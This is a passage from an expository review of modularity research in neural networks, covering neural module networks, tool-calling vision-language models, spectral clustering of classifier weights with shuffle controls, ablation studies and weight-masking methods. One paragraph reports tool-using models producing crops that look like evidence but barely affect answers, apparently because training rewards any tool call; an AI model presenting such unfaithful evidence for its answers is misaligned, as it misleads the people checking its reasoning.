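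LXMERT runs before any of the modules, and without a program it scored higher than any of the module networks did with one. It may therefore do some of the reasoning before `find` starts, and correct boxes wouldn't rule that out.

They found much the same with text. On DROP, a set of questions about paragraphs, they used a penalty that is lower when a module puts more probability on the right words. Extra supervision for the modules that find numbers and dates reduced the average penalty from 11.2 to 6.5, and the answer score rose from 65.3 to 65.7. In a separate comparison, they removed a module that could answer from the text without intermediate steps. The penalty fell from 9.5 to 6.9, but the answer score also fell, from 63.5 to 60.8.

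Having too few modules can be as harmful as having one that is too powerful. A question about the longest touchdown needs `find[touchdown]` to mark all the touchdowns and another module to pick the longest. Without the second module, `find` has to do both jobs, and its name no longer describes what it does.

A designer's label is therefore a hypothesis about a module, and it can hold for some inputs and fail for others. In the error analysis, `find` averaged 0.71 on dogs, which are common in NLVR2, but 0.22 on rolls of toilet paper and 0.05 on safety pins. Someone who checked only pictures of dogs would probably have accepted the label. (Labels that researchers generate automatically for experts in language models need the same kind of check.)

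Networks with faithful modules do not always do better on new kinds of question, so ordinary accuracy tests will not reliably favour them. Faithful modules helped on DROP, where supervising the modules raised the score from 32.3 to 78.3 when the training questions involved maximums and "greater than" and the test questions involved minimums and "less than". In three similar experiments on NLVR2, however, the least faithful network tended to do best.

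### Programs that call other models

Researchers have largely stopped training module networks of this kind. *The Quest for Visual Understanding* (2025), a survey of visual question answering, lists among their drawbacks the computation they require and their reliance on task-specific modules that transfer poorly to other datasets. *A Neurosymbolic Agent System for Compositional Visual Reasoning* (2025) traces the line from module networks to VisProg, ViperGPT and GENOME, in which a language model writes a program that calls pretrained vision models. In VisProg, according to *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025), `LOC` runs an object detector and `VQA` runs a complete question-answering model.

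The names are more trustworthy here because the detector was trained and tested on detecting objects. But a module that can answer whole questions raises the same difficulty as Layer-count. *Analyzing Modular Approaches for Visual Question Decomposition* (2023) examined ViperGPT and found that one of its five modules, the vision-language model BLIP-2, often achieved most of the full system's performance on its own, or exceeded it. Without BLIP-2, ViperGPT still kept about 84–87% of its performance. BLIP-2 was therefore often nearly sufficient but not necessary, and a program that calls it may add little to the answer. The survey *Beyond NL2Code* (2026) describes the general risk that a valid program can still feed irrelevant evidence into plausible steps.

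Many newer systems use a single vision-language model that reasons in text and calls tools, such as one that crops or enlarges part of the picture. The crops look like evidence for the answer, as the heatmaps did. *CodeV* (Hou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested two such models, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, on questions about small objects in large photographs. For each correct answer, GPT-4o checked whether any of the model's crops contained the object in question. It found the object for 57% of DeepEyes's correct answers and 43% of Pixel-Reasoner's. The test was lenient, since one good crop out of several was enough.

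Even a relevant crop may have no influence on the answer. In *FaithEyes*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) cite experiments by other groups in which corrupting the intermediate images barely changed the predictions, and removing them barely changed performance. They blame training that gives a bonus for any tool call followed by a correct answer, whether or not the call helped. As with the modules of 2020, the main remedy is to supervise the intermediate step. Hou and colleagues reward a tool call if a judge model, which is given the question and the tool's output but not the reasoning, rates the output as useful evidence. They report much more faithful tool use with no loss of accuracy. But the reward and the test of faithfulness measure nearly the same thing, so some improvement was to be expected, and neither shows that the answer depends on the crop.

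*Vis2State* (2026) instead restricts the program's input. The system first writes down the objects, relations and constraints in the picture, and the program that solves the problem receives only this description, not the image. Sum-count worked on the same principle, since its only input was the probabilities. The description can still be wrong, but a person can compare it with the picture.

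## Clustering the weights of trained image classifiers

Training may sort the neurons of an ordinary image classifier into groups, even though its designers do not specify modules as they would in a neural module network. Researchers have looked for such groups by treating the network as a graph and running a clustering algorithm on its weights. They also have to show that the neurons cluster better than expected by chance and that the groups have a function in the network.

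### Communities in layered networks

Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2017), in *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks*, put two neurons of a layer in the same community if they tend to connect to the same neurons in the layers before and after. Their method ignores weights below a threshold and fits a probabilistic model in which each community has its own pattern of likely connections. Most other methods for finding communities in a graph look for groups whose members connect mainly to one another, which doesn't suit a layered network because neurons in the same layer don't connect to each other.

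They first tested the method on a problem with a known answer. They generated data from three independent networks, each 15 neurons wide, and trained a single network, 45 neurons wide, on the combined data. The method divided the trained network back into three. They then added bundles of connections between the three original networks. The method still grouped the neurons almost correctly with up to seven extra bundles, but not with eight or more.

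Watanabe and colleagues also tested whether modular networks perform better. They trained 300 networks on data from independent sources and compared a modularity score with the error on new data. In most settings, the more modular networks made smaller errors, with correlations as strong as −0.61. But for statistics on 1,905 Japanese municipalities, the correlation was −0.03. Modularity may be associated with good performance only when the data come from separate processes.

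The municipal network did have some readable communities. One chain of them used just three inputs, including the population aged 15 to 64, to infer only the numbers of several kinds of household, such as single and elderly ones. The follow-up, *Understanding Community Structure in Layered Neural Networks* (2018), describes each community's role by the inputs and outputs related to it. Filan and colleagues point out that this line of work did not check whether trained networks are more modular than untrained ones, or than networks with the same weights shuffled, and they made both comparisons themselves.

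### Scoring a division of the network

Filan and colleagues represent a network as a graph in which every neuron is a node, including the input pixels and the outputs. The strength of the connection between two neurons is the absolute value of the weight between them. In a convolutional network, each channel is a node, and the connection strength between two channels is the sum of the absolute values of the filter weights that link them. The graph leaves out the signs of the weights, so it cannot show when connections cancel out.

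For a division into clusters $X_1, \dots, X_k$, the normalised cut is

$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}$$

Here $W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)$ is the total strength of the connections leaving cluster $i$. The volume, $\mathrm{vol}(X_i)$, is the total strength of the connections attached to each neuron, summed over the neurons in the cluster. This sum counts a connection inside the cluster twice, once for each end.

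Suppose a network has two inputs, A and B, and two hidden neurons, C and D. The weights are 3 from A to C, 1 from A to D, 1 from B to C and 3 from B to D, so each neuron has a total connection strength of 4. If A and C form one cluster and B and D the other, the two connections of strength 1 cross the boundary. Each cluster has a volume of 8, so the n-cut is 2/8 + 2/8 = 0.5. Every other division into two clusters has a higher n-cut. For example, splitting off a single neuron gives 4/4 + 4/12 ≈ 1.33, and separating the inputs from the hidden neurons cuts every connection and gives 2.

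Dividing the n-cut by the number of clusters, $k$, gives the average share of the strength attached to a cluster that leads out of it. In the example, the share is 0.5/2 = 0.25 for each cluster, but in a larger network it differs from cluster to cluster. If someone divided a network into 12 equal clusters without regard to the weights, about eleven-twelfths of the strength would lead out of each cluster, so the n-cut would be about 11.

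### How spectral clustering finds a division

Finding the division with the lowest n-cut is too slow for a network with more than a thousand neurons. Spectral clustering solves an easier version of the problem and gives a good division, though not necessarily the best one:

1. Put the connection strengths in a matrix $A$ and each neuron's total strength on the diagonal of a matrix $D$, then compute $L = I - D^{-1}A$, the normalised Laplacian.
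2. Find the $k$ eigenvectors of $L$ with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector assigns one number to every neuron. When the eigenvalue is small, a neuron's number is close to the weighted average of its neighbours' numbers, so strongly connected neurons get similar numbers.
3. Use each neuron's $k$ numbers as its coordinates.
4. Group the resulting points with k-means, a standard algorithm that puts nearby points in the same cluster.

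For the four-neuron network, the eigenvalues are 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 2. The first eigenvector assigns 1 to every neuron. The second assigns 1 to A and C and −1 to B and D. We can check this for neuron A, whose neighbours have a weighted average of (3 × 1 + 1 × (−1))/4 = 0.5. A's own number exceeds this average by 0.5, which equals the eigenvalue times A's number. With two clusters, A and C are at the point (1, 1) and B and D are at (1, −1), so k-means separates them easily.

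The researcher has to choose $k$. A common rule, which *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) uses, is to sort the eigenvalues and set $k$ to the number that come before the largest gap. In the example, the largest gap is between the second and third eigenvalues, so the rule correctly gives two clusters. Filan and colleagues instead used 12 clusters for every network in their main experiments and checked some of the results with other values of $k$.

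### The shuffle control

A low n-cut does not prove that training arranged the weights into groups. A network with a few large weights and many tiny ones may be easy to divide regardless of where the large ones are. Filan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of clusterability. Absolute clusterability is the n-cut itself, where lower means more clusterable. Relative clusterability compares the network's n-cut with the n-cuts of copies in which they randomly shuffled the weights within each layer. Shuffling changes only the arrangement of the weights, so each layer keeps the same number of zeros.

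In the four-neuron network there are six ways to arrange two 3s and two 1s. In two of them the large weights connect separate pairs of neurons, and the n-cut is 0.5. In the other four, both large weights meet at the same neuron. If that neuron is A, the best division still pairs A with one of the hidden neurons, but the connections between the clusters have a total strength of 4, and the clusters have volumes of 10 and 6. The n-cut is 4/10 + 4/6 ≈ 1.07. The original arrangement is one of the two with the lower n-cut, but it would not count as unusual because those two are a third of the possible arrangements.

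Large networks have so many possible arrangements that ties are not a concern. Most experiments compared each network with 50 shuffled copies and counted how many networks had a lower n-cut than all 50 of their copies. About 1 in 51 networks would do so by chance.

### Fully connected networks

The main experiments used multilayer perceptrons, networks in which every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. They had four hidden layers of 256 neurons each and learned to classify MNIST digits or FashionMNIST clothes. Filan and colleagues measured each network before and after pruning 90% of its weights. They chose pruning because pressure to limit connections may be one cause of modularity in animals.

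They also compared three common training methods that reduce overfitting. Dropout switches off random neurons during training. L1 regularisation penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, and L2 the sum of their squares. The table gives averages over five MNIST networks of each kind. All the networks were about 98% accurate on test images.

| Training | Pruned | n-cut | n-cut of shuffled copies | Networks below all 50 copies |
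|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout | no | 9.97 | 10.30 | 5 of 5 |
| L1 | no | 9.06 | 6.50 | 0 of 5 |
| L2 | no | 9.64 | 9.39 | 1 of 5 |
| Ordinary | yes | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout | yes | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| L1 | yes | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| L2 | yes | 8.34 | 8.60 | 3 of 5 |

Before training, the n-cut of such networks is between 10.2 and 10.4, so training alone lowers it only slightly. Pruning lowers it much more, but it also lowers the n-cut of the shuffled copies, so most of the improvement comes from having fewer connections. In the pruned ordinary networks, about 74% of the connection strength attached to a cluster leads out of it, compared with 77% in the shuffled copies. The weights are therefore reliably, but only slightly, more clustered than they would be by chance.

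Dropout has a larger effect, and the share that leaves falls to 70%. This is surprising, because dropout should discourage a neuron from depending on a small group of others, any of which might be switched off. An earlier version of the study, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), lists the reason for the effect as an open question. Among the pruned networks, dropout also lowered test accuracy, from 98.4% to 97.9% on MNIST and from 89.4% to 86.7% on FashionMNIST.

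With L1 regularisation, the shuffled copies are strangely far easier to divide than the trained networks, probably because splitting off tiny isolated groups gives a low n-cut. L1 regularisation leaves a few large weights among many that are nearly zero, and scattering the large ones at random probably leaves some pairs of neurons connected to little else. Each such pair counts as an almost perfect cluster. Filan and colleagues saw something similar in networks trained with L2 regularisation, where the n-cut was sometimes close to zero because a few small groups were almost disconnected from the rest. They retrained those networks until the n-cut was well above zero, which was reasonable but means that the L2 averages leave out the odd cases.

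### Fewer clusters

The 2020 experiments mostly used four clusters and 320 shuffled copies of each network. Pruned MNIST networks had an average n-cut of 2.00, compared with 2.04 for the copies, and seven of the ten networks had lower n-cuts than all 320 of their copies. With dropout, the average was 1.84, and all ten networks had lower n-cuts than all their copies. But with four clusters, an n-cut of 2.00 means that, on average, half of a cluster's connection strength goes to other clusters, and dropout reduces this only to 46%. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* describes the trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

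With two clusters, no network trained on MNIST or FashionMNIST had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffled copies. The n-cuts of both trained and shuffled networks were between 0.31 and 0.33. This is probably because the split with the lowest n-cut falls between layers, which would make the two "modules" just the early and late parts of the network. The first set of weights has 784 × 256 ≈ 200,000 entries, while the next three have about 65,500 each. If all the weights were equally large, a cut between the first and second hidden layers would give an n-cut of about 0.34, and shuffling weights within layers would not change it.

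The CIFAR-10 photographs gave mixed results. The researchers shrank them and turned them grey to fit the same network, which then classified only about 42% of them correctly. With four clusters and no dropout, only one of the ten networks had a lower n-cut than all its copies, and five had a higher n-cut than all of them. With dropout, nine of the ten had a lower n-cut than all their copies. With two clusters, nine of the ten passed this test both with and without dropout, although the digit and clothes networks had failed it. It is hard to explain all these results, except by saying that how a network's weights cluster depends a good deal on what it learned.

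### Where the clusters come from

One possible cause is that different parts of a network compute different things independently. Filan and colleagues tested this with pictures of two narrow digits side by side. In the "same" version, the digits are equal and the network has to output that digit. In the "different" version, the digits are random and the network has to output the last digit of their sum. The second task favors processing each half separately and then combining the results.

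After pruning, the networks for the "different" task had an n-cut of 8.46, compared with 9.18 for their shuffled copies, a gap of 0.72. For the "same" task, the n-cuts were 8.92 and 9.04, a gap of 0.12. With pictures of clothes, the gaps were 0.41 and 0.35, so the difference between the tasks nearly disappeared.

Hod and colleagues examined which pixels the clusters responded to in a network trained on the "different" task with digits. Almost all the clusters in the first hidden layer responded mainly to one half of the picture, and this preference was much stronger than in random groups of neurons. This is the clearest case in either study of clusters whose role a person can name, although the experimenters had built the division into the task.

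Another test used a task with even more obvious parts. The network received two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and had to compute 512 polynomials at once, which were all the sums that can be made from nine terms such as $x$, $y^2$ and $x^2y$. It would make sense for the network to compute each term once and reuse it. The pruned networks did cluster well, with an n-cut of 8.01 compared with 9.30 for their copies.

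To test whether separate regions handle separate kinds of picture, Filan and colleagues mixed MNIST with images of vertical lines that the network had to count. If each kind had its own region, the mixture should have produced a lower n-cut than either set alone. Instead, the n-cut was 7.96, between 7.36 for lines alone and 8.88 for digits alone. In the 2020 version of this experiment, mixing MNIST with CIFAR-10 did give a lower n-cut than either alone, so the two results conflict.

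The most troubling result for the idea of useful sub-tasks comes from networks trained on images of pure noise with random labels. With 60,000 images, the networks could not learn the labels. Before pruning, their n-cut stayed at the level of an untrained network, and after pruning it was no lower than that of the shuffled copies, even when training lasted 1,000 passes through the data instead of 20. So training does not automatically produce clusters. But with only 3,000 images, the networks could memorise the labels. After pruning, these networks had an n-cut of 8.75, compared with 9.15 for their shuffled copies, and all ten had a lower n-cut than every copy.

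These networks were as clusterable as those that had learned to read digits, even though random labels contain no sub-tasks that a person could name. A low n-cut therefore suggests that a network has learned something, but not that its clusters correspond to sensible parts of the problem.

*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* also tests how much of the effect comes from which connections survive pruning, rather than from their strength. The researchers made stricter copies by shuffling only the non-zero weights, which preserved the pattern of connections. For MNIST networks with dropout and four clusters, the average n-cut was 2.04 for the ordinary copies, 1.90 for the stricter ones and 1.84 for the networks themselves, so the pattern of connections accounts for about two-thirds of the difference. For FashionMNIST without dropout, none of the ten networks had a lower n-cut than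 all 320 of the stricter copies, although all ten had a lower n-cut than the ordinary ones.

### Convolutional networks

Small convolutional networks mostly failed to get lower n-cuts than their shuffled copies. After pruning, networks with three layers of 64 channels had a higher n-cut on MNIST than their copies (10.46 compared with 10.03). Only unpruned networks trained with L2 regularisation reliably had lower n-cuts than their copies, and they lost this advantage after pruning. Filan and colleagues also repeated the two-digit tasks with the digits in separate colour channels, because convolutional filters treat the left and right of a picture alike. The "different" task again gave somewhat lower n-cuts than the "same" task, but no pruned network had a lower n-cut than all its copies.

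A larger network, a version of VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, gave one of the strongest results in the study. With dropout and pruning, its n-cut was 6.34, compared with 7.98 for the copies, and its test accuracy of 90.5% was no worse than without pruning. Without dropout, its n-cut was 8.13, compared with 3.60 for the copies, probably again because of small isolated groups.

They also tested six networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They compared each one with 100 shuffled copies. The last column of the table is the n-cut divided by 12.

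| Network | n-cut | n-cut of shuffled copies | Strength leaving a cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 7.80 | 8.21 | 65% |
| VGG-19 | 7.33 | 7.66 | 61% |
| ResNet-18 | 7.90 | 8.51 | 66% |
| ResNet-34 | 6.32 | 6.38 | 53% |
| ResNet-50 | 4.13 | 4.19 | 34% |
| Inception-V3 | 2.91 | 2.94 | 24% |

Each network had a lower n-cut than at least 99 of its 100 shuffled copies, though nobody had pruned these networks or trained them to be modular. In Inception-V3, only a quarter of the connection strength leaves a cluster, so it looks the most promising for studying one part at a time. Its shuffled copies have almost as low an n-cut, so nearly all of this separation comes from the architecture, whose layers have parallel branches. ResNet-34's n-cut is dozens of standard deviations below the average for its shuffled copies. This difference is very unlikely to be chance, but it is less than 1% of the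 n-cut and makes the network hardly any easier to understand.

### Switching off clusters

The n-cut depends only on the weights, so it can't show whether a cluster has a function. In the 2020 study, the researchers first tried to test this by ablation, using one pruned FashionMNIST network that was trained with dropout and divided into ten clusters. Switching off a whole cluster would do a lot of damage whatever its function, so they switched off only the part of a cluster in a single layer. They called such a part important if it contained at least 5% of the layer's neurons and if switching it off reduced accuracy by more than one percentage point and by more than switching off any of 100 random groups of the same size. Several parts met all three criteria, but many were too small or had too little effect on accuracy.

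They then switched off important parts in pairs to see which depend on which. Suppose removing part X lowers accuracy by 5 points, but has no further effect once part Y, in a later layer, is off. The obvious explanation is that everything useful from X passes through Y. They used such cases to draw a diagram of how information flows between parts, and several parts of the same cluster seemed to feed one another. According to the transparency argument, modularity should make this sort of diagram possible, but this one covers a single small network and its boxes have numbers instead of names.

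*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* warns that people might mistake a limited degree of transparency for a great one and wrongly feel assured that a system is safe. It adds that the work gives almost no understanding of what the individual modules do.

### Importance and coherence

Hod and colleagues extended these tests to more networks, using four clustering methods. They clustered each network either by its weights or by how closely its neurons' activations correlate, and either across the whole network or one layer at a time. They used 16 clusters for small networks and 32 for ImageNet networks. They again treated the part of a cluster in each layer as a separate group, and compared each group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

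A group is important if switching it off lowers accuracy a lot. It is coherent if its neurons respond to the same thing, which they measured in three ways:

- **Visualisation score.** An algorithm adjusts the pixels of an image until the neurons in the group are as active as possible in total. If one image can strongly excite the whole group, its neurons probably detect related features.
- **Output entropy.** The network then classifies this image. If it strongly favours one answer, the group may be specific to that class.
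- **Class range.** This is the difference between the classes that suffer most and least when the group is off. A "dog module" would have a large range, because its loss would harm dogs and little else.

They summarised the comparisons with the random groups in two ways. The first is based on ranks. With 19 random groups, a real group can take any of 20 places, which correspond to percentiles $p$ of 0.025 for first place, 0.075 for second, and so on up to 0.975 for last. The Fisher statistic for a network with $n$ groups is

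$$F = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i$$

If the real groups were no different from random ones, all 20 places would be equally likely and $-\log p$ would average 0.98. A statistic well above 0.98 means unusually many groups rank near the top. First place adds 3.69 to the sum and last place adds 0.03, so a few high-ranking groups can outweigh several low-ranking ones.

The second summary, the effect measure, describes the size of the difference between real and random groups. It is the average of $2x/(x+\mu)$ over all real groups, where $x$ is a group's score and $\mu$ is the mean score of its random counterparts. It can range from 0 to 2, and it is 1 when real and random groups score the same.

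The Fisher statistic and the effect measure can disagree. Suppose a network has four groups, and removing a random group of the same size always lowers accuracy by 2 points on average. Removing either of two real groups lowers it by 3 points, and these groups rank first. Removing either of the other two has no effect, and they rank last. The Fisher statistic is (3.69 + 3.69 + 0.03 + 0.03)/4 = 1.86, which looks impressive. But the effect measure is only (1.2 + 1.2 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.6, because the average real group matters less than a random one. Both results are correct, because the clustering found two groups worth studying and two that were not.

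The table gives results for clusters based on the weights of the whole network. Each cell shows the Fisher statistic, then the effect measure. A dash means the test was not reported.

| Network | Importance | Visualisation score | Class range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron, MNIST | 2.13 / 1.12 | 1.32 / 1.00 | 0.91 / 0.70 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 1.29 / 0.84 | 1.10 / 1.00 | 0.84 / 0.53 |
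| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 / 0.68 | 1.46 / 0.87 | 2.12 / 0.41 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 / 1.21 | 1.72 / 1.04 | 0.49 / 0.79 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | – | 1.91 / 1.06 | – |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.42 / 0.93 | – | 1.13 / 0.96 |

The Fisher statistic for importance was significantly above 0.98 in 19 of the 20 combinations of network and clustering method, so clustering finds important groups more often than chance. But the effect measure was above 1 in only seven of the 20, which means that the typical group was often less important than a random one. The main exception is VGG-16, whose effect measure of 1.21 means that removing one of its groups did roughly one and a half times as much damage as removing a random group.

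The visualisation scores were significantly high in 15 of the 20 combinations, but the effect measures in the table are less consistent. Real groups scored roughly 9% higher than random ones in VGG-16 and 13% higher in VGG-19, about the same in the two MNIST networks, and roughly 23% lower in the CIFAR-10 network. Judged by the visualisation scores, clustering finds groups whose neurons respond to related features, even where the typical group is no better than a random one. Hod and colleagues got the highest scores, with Fisher statistics of 2.34 and 2.67, when they clustered the CIFAR-10 network's neurons by activation. This result is partly circular, since neurons that are usually active together should be easy to excite together. Circularity can't be the whole explanation, though, because clusters based on weights did about as well in the ImageNet networks.

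The groups were not specific to classes. The class range was significantly high in only two of the 20 combinations, both in the CIFAR-10 network, and output entropy also gave few positive results. In VGG-16, the Fisher statistic for class range was 0.49, so removing a real group harmed the classes more evenly than removing a random one. This method is therefore unlikely to find a module for a single class, such as dogs. The groups may detect textures, shapes or parts that many classes share, which would still be useful to know, but the measures don't identify those features.

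Redundancy could also explain coherence. If several neurons are near-copies of one another, clustering will put them together, and the group will be coherent even if it does nothing interesting. In the first of two replies, Hod and colleagues argued that clustering by activation should find copies better than clustering by weights, yet it did not reliably give more important or coherent groups. This reply is fair for most of the networks, but not for the visualisation scores on CIFAR-10.

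Their second reply is that networks trained without dropout or L2 regularisation, which should contain fewer copies, often scored higher. This claim is hard to assess because the paper's ablation and visualisation tables give the same figures for these networks, so at least one set is presumably a copying error.

The study also found little difference between clustering by weights and by activations, or between clustering a whole network and one layer at a time. This is encouraging for clustering by weights, which needs no data. Hod and colleagues recommend it as a way to screen a large network for groups worth examining more closely. They acknowledge that importance and coherence are only proxies, and that their method does not identify what a group does or how groups work together. A researcher who wants to find where a network performs a particular task has to start from the task, for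 example by searching for a mask that keeps only the weights needed for it.

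## Finding modules by masking weights

Clustering usually puts each neuron in one group, but two functions can share a neuron and still use different weights attached to it. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) therefore look for the individual weights a network uses for a particular function, such as addition.

They ask whether a network uses different weights for different functions (specialisation) and whether it uses the same weights whenever it needs the same function (reuse). Both matter to someone trying to understand the network. Without reuse, a person who understands how the network adds in one place still has to find and understand every other place where it adds.

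### Learning a mask

1. Train the network on the whole task, then freeze its weights.
2. Give each weight $i$ a number $l_i$, which sets the probability of keeping it, $1/(1+e^{-l_i})$. Every weight starts with a probability of 0.9.
3. Draw a mask of ones and zeros from these probabilities, multiply the weights by it, and run the network on examples of the chosen function only.
4. Adjust the numbers $l_i$ to reduce the network's errors plus a penalty, $\alpha\sum_i l_i$. The penalty pushes every probability down, so only weights that help with the function stay likely to survive.
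5. At the end, keep the weights with a probability above 0.5.

The mask contains only ones and zeros because values in between could rescale the weights and build a new function instead of finding an existing one. If the penalty strength, $\alpha$, is too low, the mask keeps unnecessary weights, and the modules appear to share more weights than they do. If $\alpha$ is too high, the mask removes essential weights. Csordás and colleagues raise $\alpha$ until a mask for the full task starts to lose accuracy, then lower it slightly.

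Running the network with only the kept weights tests whether they are sufficient for the function. Inverting the mask removes those weights and keeps the rest, which tests whether the removed weights are necessary for that function and no other.

### Addition and multiplication

The first test network received two two-digit numbers and an instruction to add or multiply them, and had to output the last two digits of the result. Both operations used the same input and output neurons, which encourages sharing. The mask for multiplication kept 3.8 times as many weights as the mask for addition, and the two masks overlapped more in the input and output layers than in the layers between them.

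With only the addition weights, a feed-forward network added perfectly but got every multiplication wrong, usually giving the sum instead. An LSTM mostly gave answers that fitted neither operation.

The inverted masks showed less separation. Without its addition weights, the feed-forward network got 69% of multiplications and 13% of additions right. Without its multiplication weights, it got 17% of multiplications and 20% of additions right. The LSTM got 6% or less right on both operations, whichever set of weights was removed. Csordás and colleagues conclude that networks tend to specialise, but accept that the separation here is limited.

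### Two additions

The second task was to compute $a+b$ and $c+d$, with separate input and output neurons for each pair. The same hidden weights could compute both sums. A feed-forward network can't use the same weights for two sums in a single pass, so it received one pair at a time. The masks for the two pairs still had few weights in common. The table shows accuracy after removing the weights for one pair. Guessing would score about 1%.

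| Network | Weights removed | Accuracy on pair 1 | Accuracy on pair 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | pair 1 | 20% | 94% |
| Feed-forward | pair 2 | 92% | 21% |
| LSTM | pair 1 | 2% | 100% |
| LSTM | pair 2 | 99% | 2% |

This double dissociation is less clean than it looks, because the inverted mask also cuts a pair's own input and output connections, so that pair was bound to fail. Csordás and colleagues repeated the test, inverting the mask only in the hidden layers and keeping the input and output weights that the full task needs. Removing pair 1's hidden weights left the feed-forward network at 7% on pair 1 and 62% on pair 2, and the LSTM at 16% and 97%. The two adders still look separate in the LSTM, but rather less so in the feed-forward network.

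In a third version, Csordás and colleagues left every input and output weight in place and removed only one pair's hidden weights. Accuracy was around 90% on both pairs, including the pair whose weights they had removed. The networks apparently contain several subnetworks that can each do the sum, and the mask had isolated one of them, so the hidden weights in the mask were sufficient but not necessary. The researchers could not explain why this happens only when all the input and output weights are present.

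### Specialisation without reuse

They found the same lack of reuse with MNIST digits whose pixels they scrambled in 11 ways. A network could relearn its first layer to undo each scrambling and reuse everything after that. They trained a network on one scrambling after another, freezing the weights that each one used and giving the network a new first layer each time. While the network had spare capacity, less than 20% of the weights used for a new scrambling came from earlier ones, although nearly all of them could have. Sharing rose when the network filled up, or when they set the starting probabilities to favour old weights.

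The masks can reveal sharing when it exists. In one control, the researchers copied pair 1's input and output weights to pair 2, which made the two pairs indistinguishable to the hidden layers. The hidden parts of the two masks then overlapped almost completely.

Csordás and colleagues suggest that networks don't reuse an adder because getting data to it is hard. The network would have to deliver numbers from different places in the same format, then send each result to the right output. Ordinary weights have to route the data as well as transform it, and training doesn't seem to produce weights that do both.

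### Does the full network use the subnetwork?

Choosing which weights to keep can make even a network with random weights perform some tasks fairly well. A mask might therefore produce a subnetwork that performs a task but that the full network doesn't use for that task. To check this, Csordás and colleagues applied masks to only the early or only the late layers. If masking had changed the computation, the masked layers should no longer work with the unmasked ones.

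Accuracy fell only slightly in almost every case, except when the early layers of a large feed-forward network for double addition were masked. A smaller version of the network didn't show the same drop. If the large network contains several parallel subnetworks, masking half the layers could cut some of them in two, which would explain the difference. The check suggests that the format of the signals isn't a problem, but it doesn't show how much the full network normally relies on the subnetwork.

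*Break It Down* (2023) uses a similar method but replaces the random draws with a deterministic search. It looks for the smallest subnetwork that performs a chosen sub-task. If the network is composed of separate routines, removing that subnetwork should do little damage to the rest.

### Commands and photographs

SCAN is a set of artificial commands that a network translates into actions, so that "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP. Networks often fail on combinations that were missing from their training data. A network may have learned a rule for "twice" but fail to apply it to "jump", or it may have learned only the specific combinations in that data.

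To separate these explanations, Csordás and colleagues trained an LSTM and a transformer on all kinds of combination, then trained masks on restricted sets, such as one in which "jump" appeared only by itself. Other commands in that set still needed "twice", so a general rule should have survived the masking and worked for "jump" too. Instead, accuracy fell sharply on the combinations missing from the restricted set. In the LSTM, the mask had removed almost half the output-layer weights for JUMP, which suggests the network used them to recognise particular combinations. But the penalty removes anything the restricted set can do without, so it might also damage a network that had learned the rule and stored it redundantly.

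For image classifiers, they compared a mask trained on all ten CIFAR-10 classes with one trained on only nine, keeping the output layer's connections to the missing class. Accuracy on the missing class fell by 40–60% in a small convolutional network and by almost 100% for some classes in the much deeper ResNet-110, while accuracy on the other classes barely fell. Switching off clusters of neurons, as Hod and colleagues did, rarely had such a selective effect, so some weights may serve a single class even where no neurons do.

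Without the airplane weights, the network often misclassified airplanes as birds or ships, which also tend to appear against blue backgrounds. But those weights don't necessarily detect airplanes, because a mask trained without airplanes can also remove weights that only keep the network from classifying airplanes as birds.

### What a neuron responds to and what it affects

Masking selects weights by their effect on the network's output, while clustering by activation groups neurons by how they respond to the input. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, tested whether these two ways of defining a neuron's function give the same modules. They call measures based on the neuron's response to the input "upstream" and measures based on its effect on the output "downstream".

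They used 249 small networks trained on MNIST, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. Two neurons are similar upstream if their activations vary together across images, or if they react to changes in the same pixels. They are similar downstream if they have similar effects on the outputs, or if the effect of one on the loss depends on the other. They computed each of these four measures with and without normalisation, giving eight in total.

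For each measure, they searched for the division of a layer with the highest Newman modularity score, the $Q$ that Béna and Goodman used for connections:

$$Q = \sum_c \left(e_c - a_c^2\right)$$

Here $e_c$ is the share of total similarity that is between pairs of neurons in cluster $c$. If each pair's similarity is split equally between its two neurons, $a_c$ is the share that goes to neurons in the cluster. The share expected inside the cluster by chance is $a_c^2$.

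Suppose a layer has four neurons. The similarity is 3 between neurons 1 and 2, 3 between neurons 3 and 4, and 0.5 for each of the other four pairs, for a total of 8. If each strong pair is a cluster, then each cluster has $e_c$ = 3/8 and $a_c$ = 1/2, so $Q$ = 2 × (0.375 − 0.25) = 0.25. Putting all four neurons in one cluster gives $Q$ = 1 − 1 = 0. The search also determines the number of clusters, which was usually between two and six.

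The upstream measures mostly agreed with one another about which neurons belong together, and so did the downstream measures. The two families agreed little with each other, and training reduced the difference only slightly. For example, two neurons may both respond to a loop at the top of a digit, but one raises the score for 8 and the other the score for 9. A person who labels a cluster from the images that activate it may therefore describe its input correctly and still be wrong about how it affects the output. Lange and colleagues note that MNIST may have no meaningful modular solution, so the two kinds of measure might agree better on a task with separable parts.

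The study also suggests why dropout makes networks easier to cluster. Dropout raised $Q$ more than L1 or L2 regularisation did, although Lange and colleagues had expected it to lower $Q$ by spreading each function over many neurons. The number of clusters barely changed, but the neurons within each cluster became near-copies of one another, presumably so that one could replace another that dropout switched off. A high $Q$ may therefore reflect redundancy among neurons more than a division of functions between clusters.

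### Four kinds of reasoning in language models

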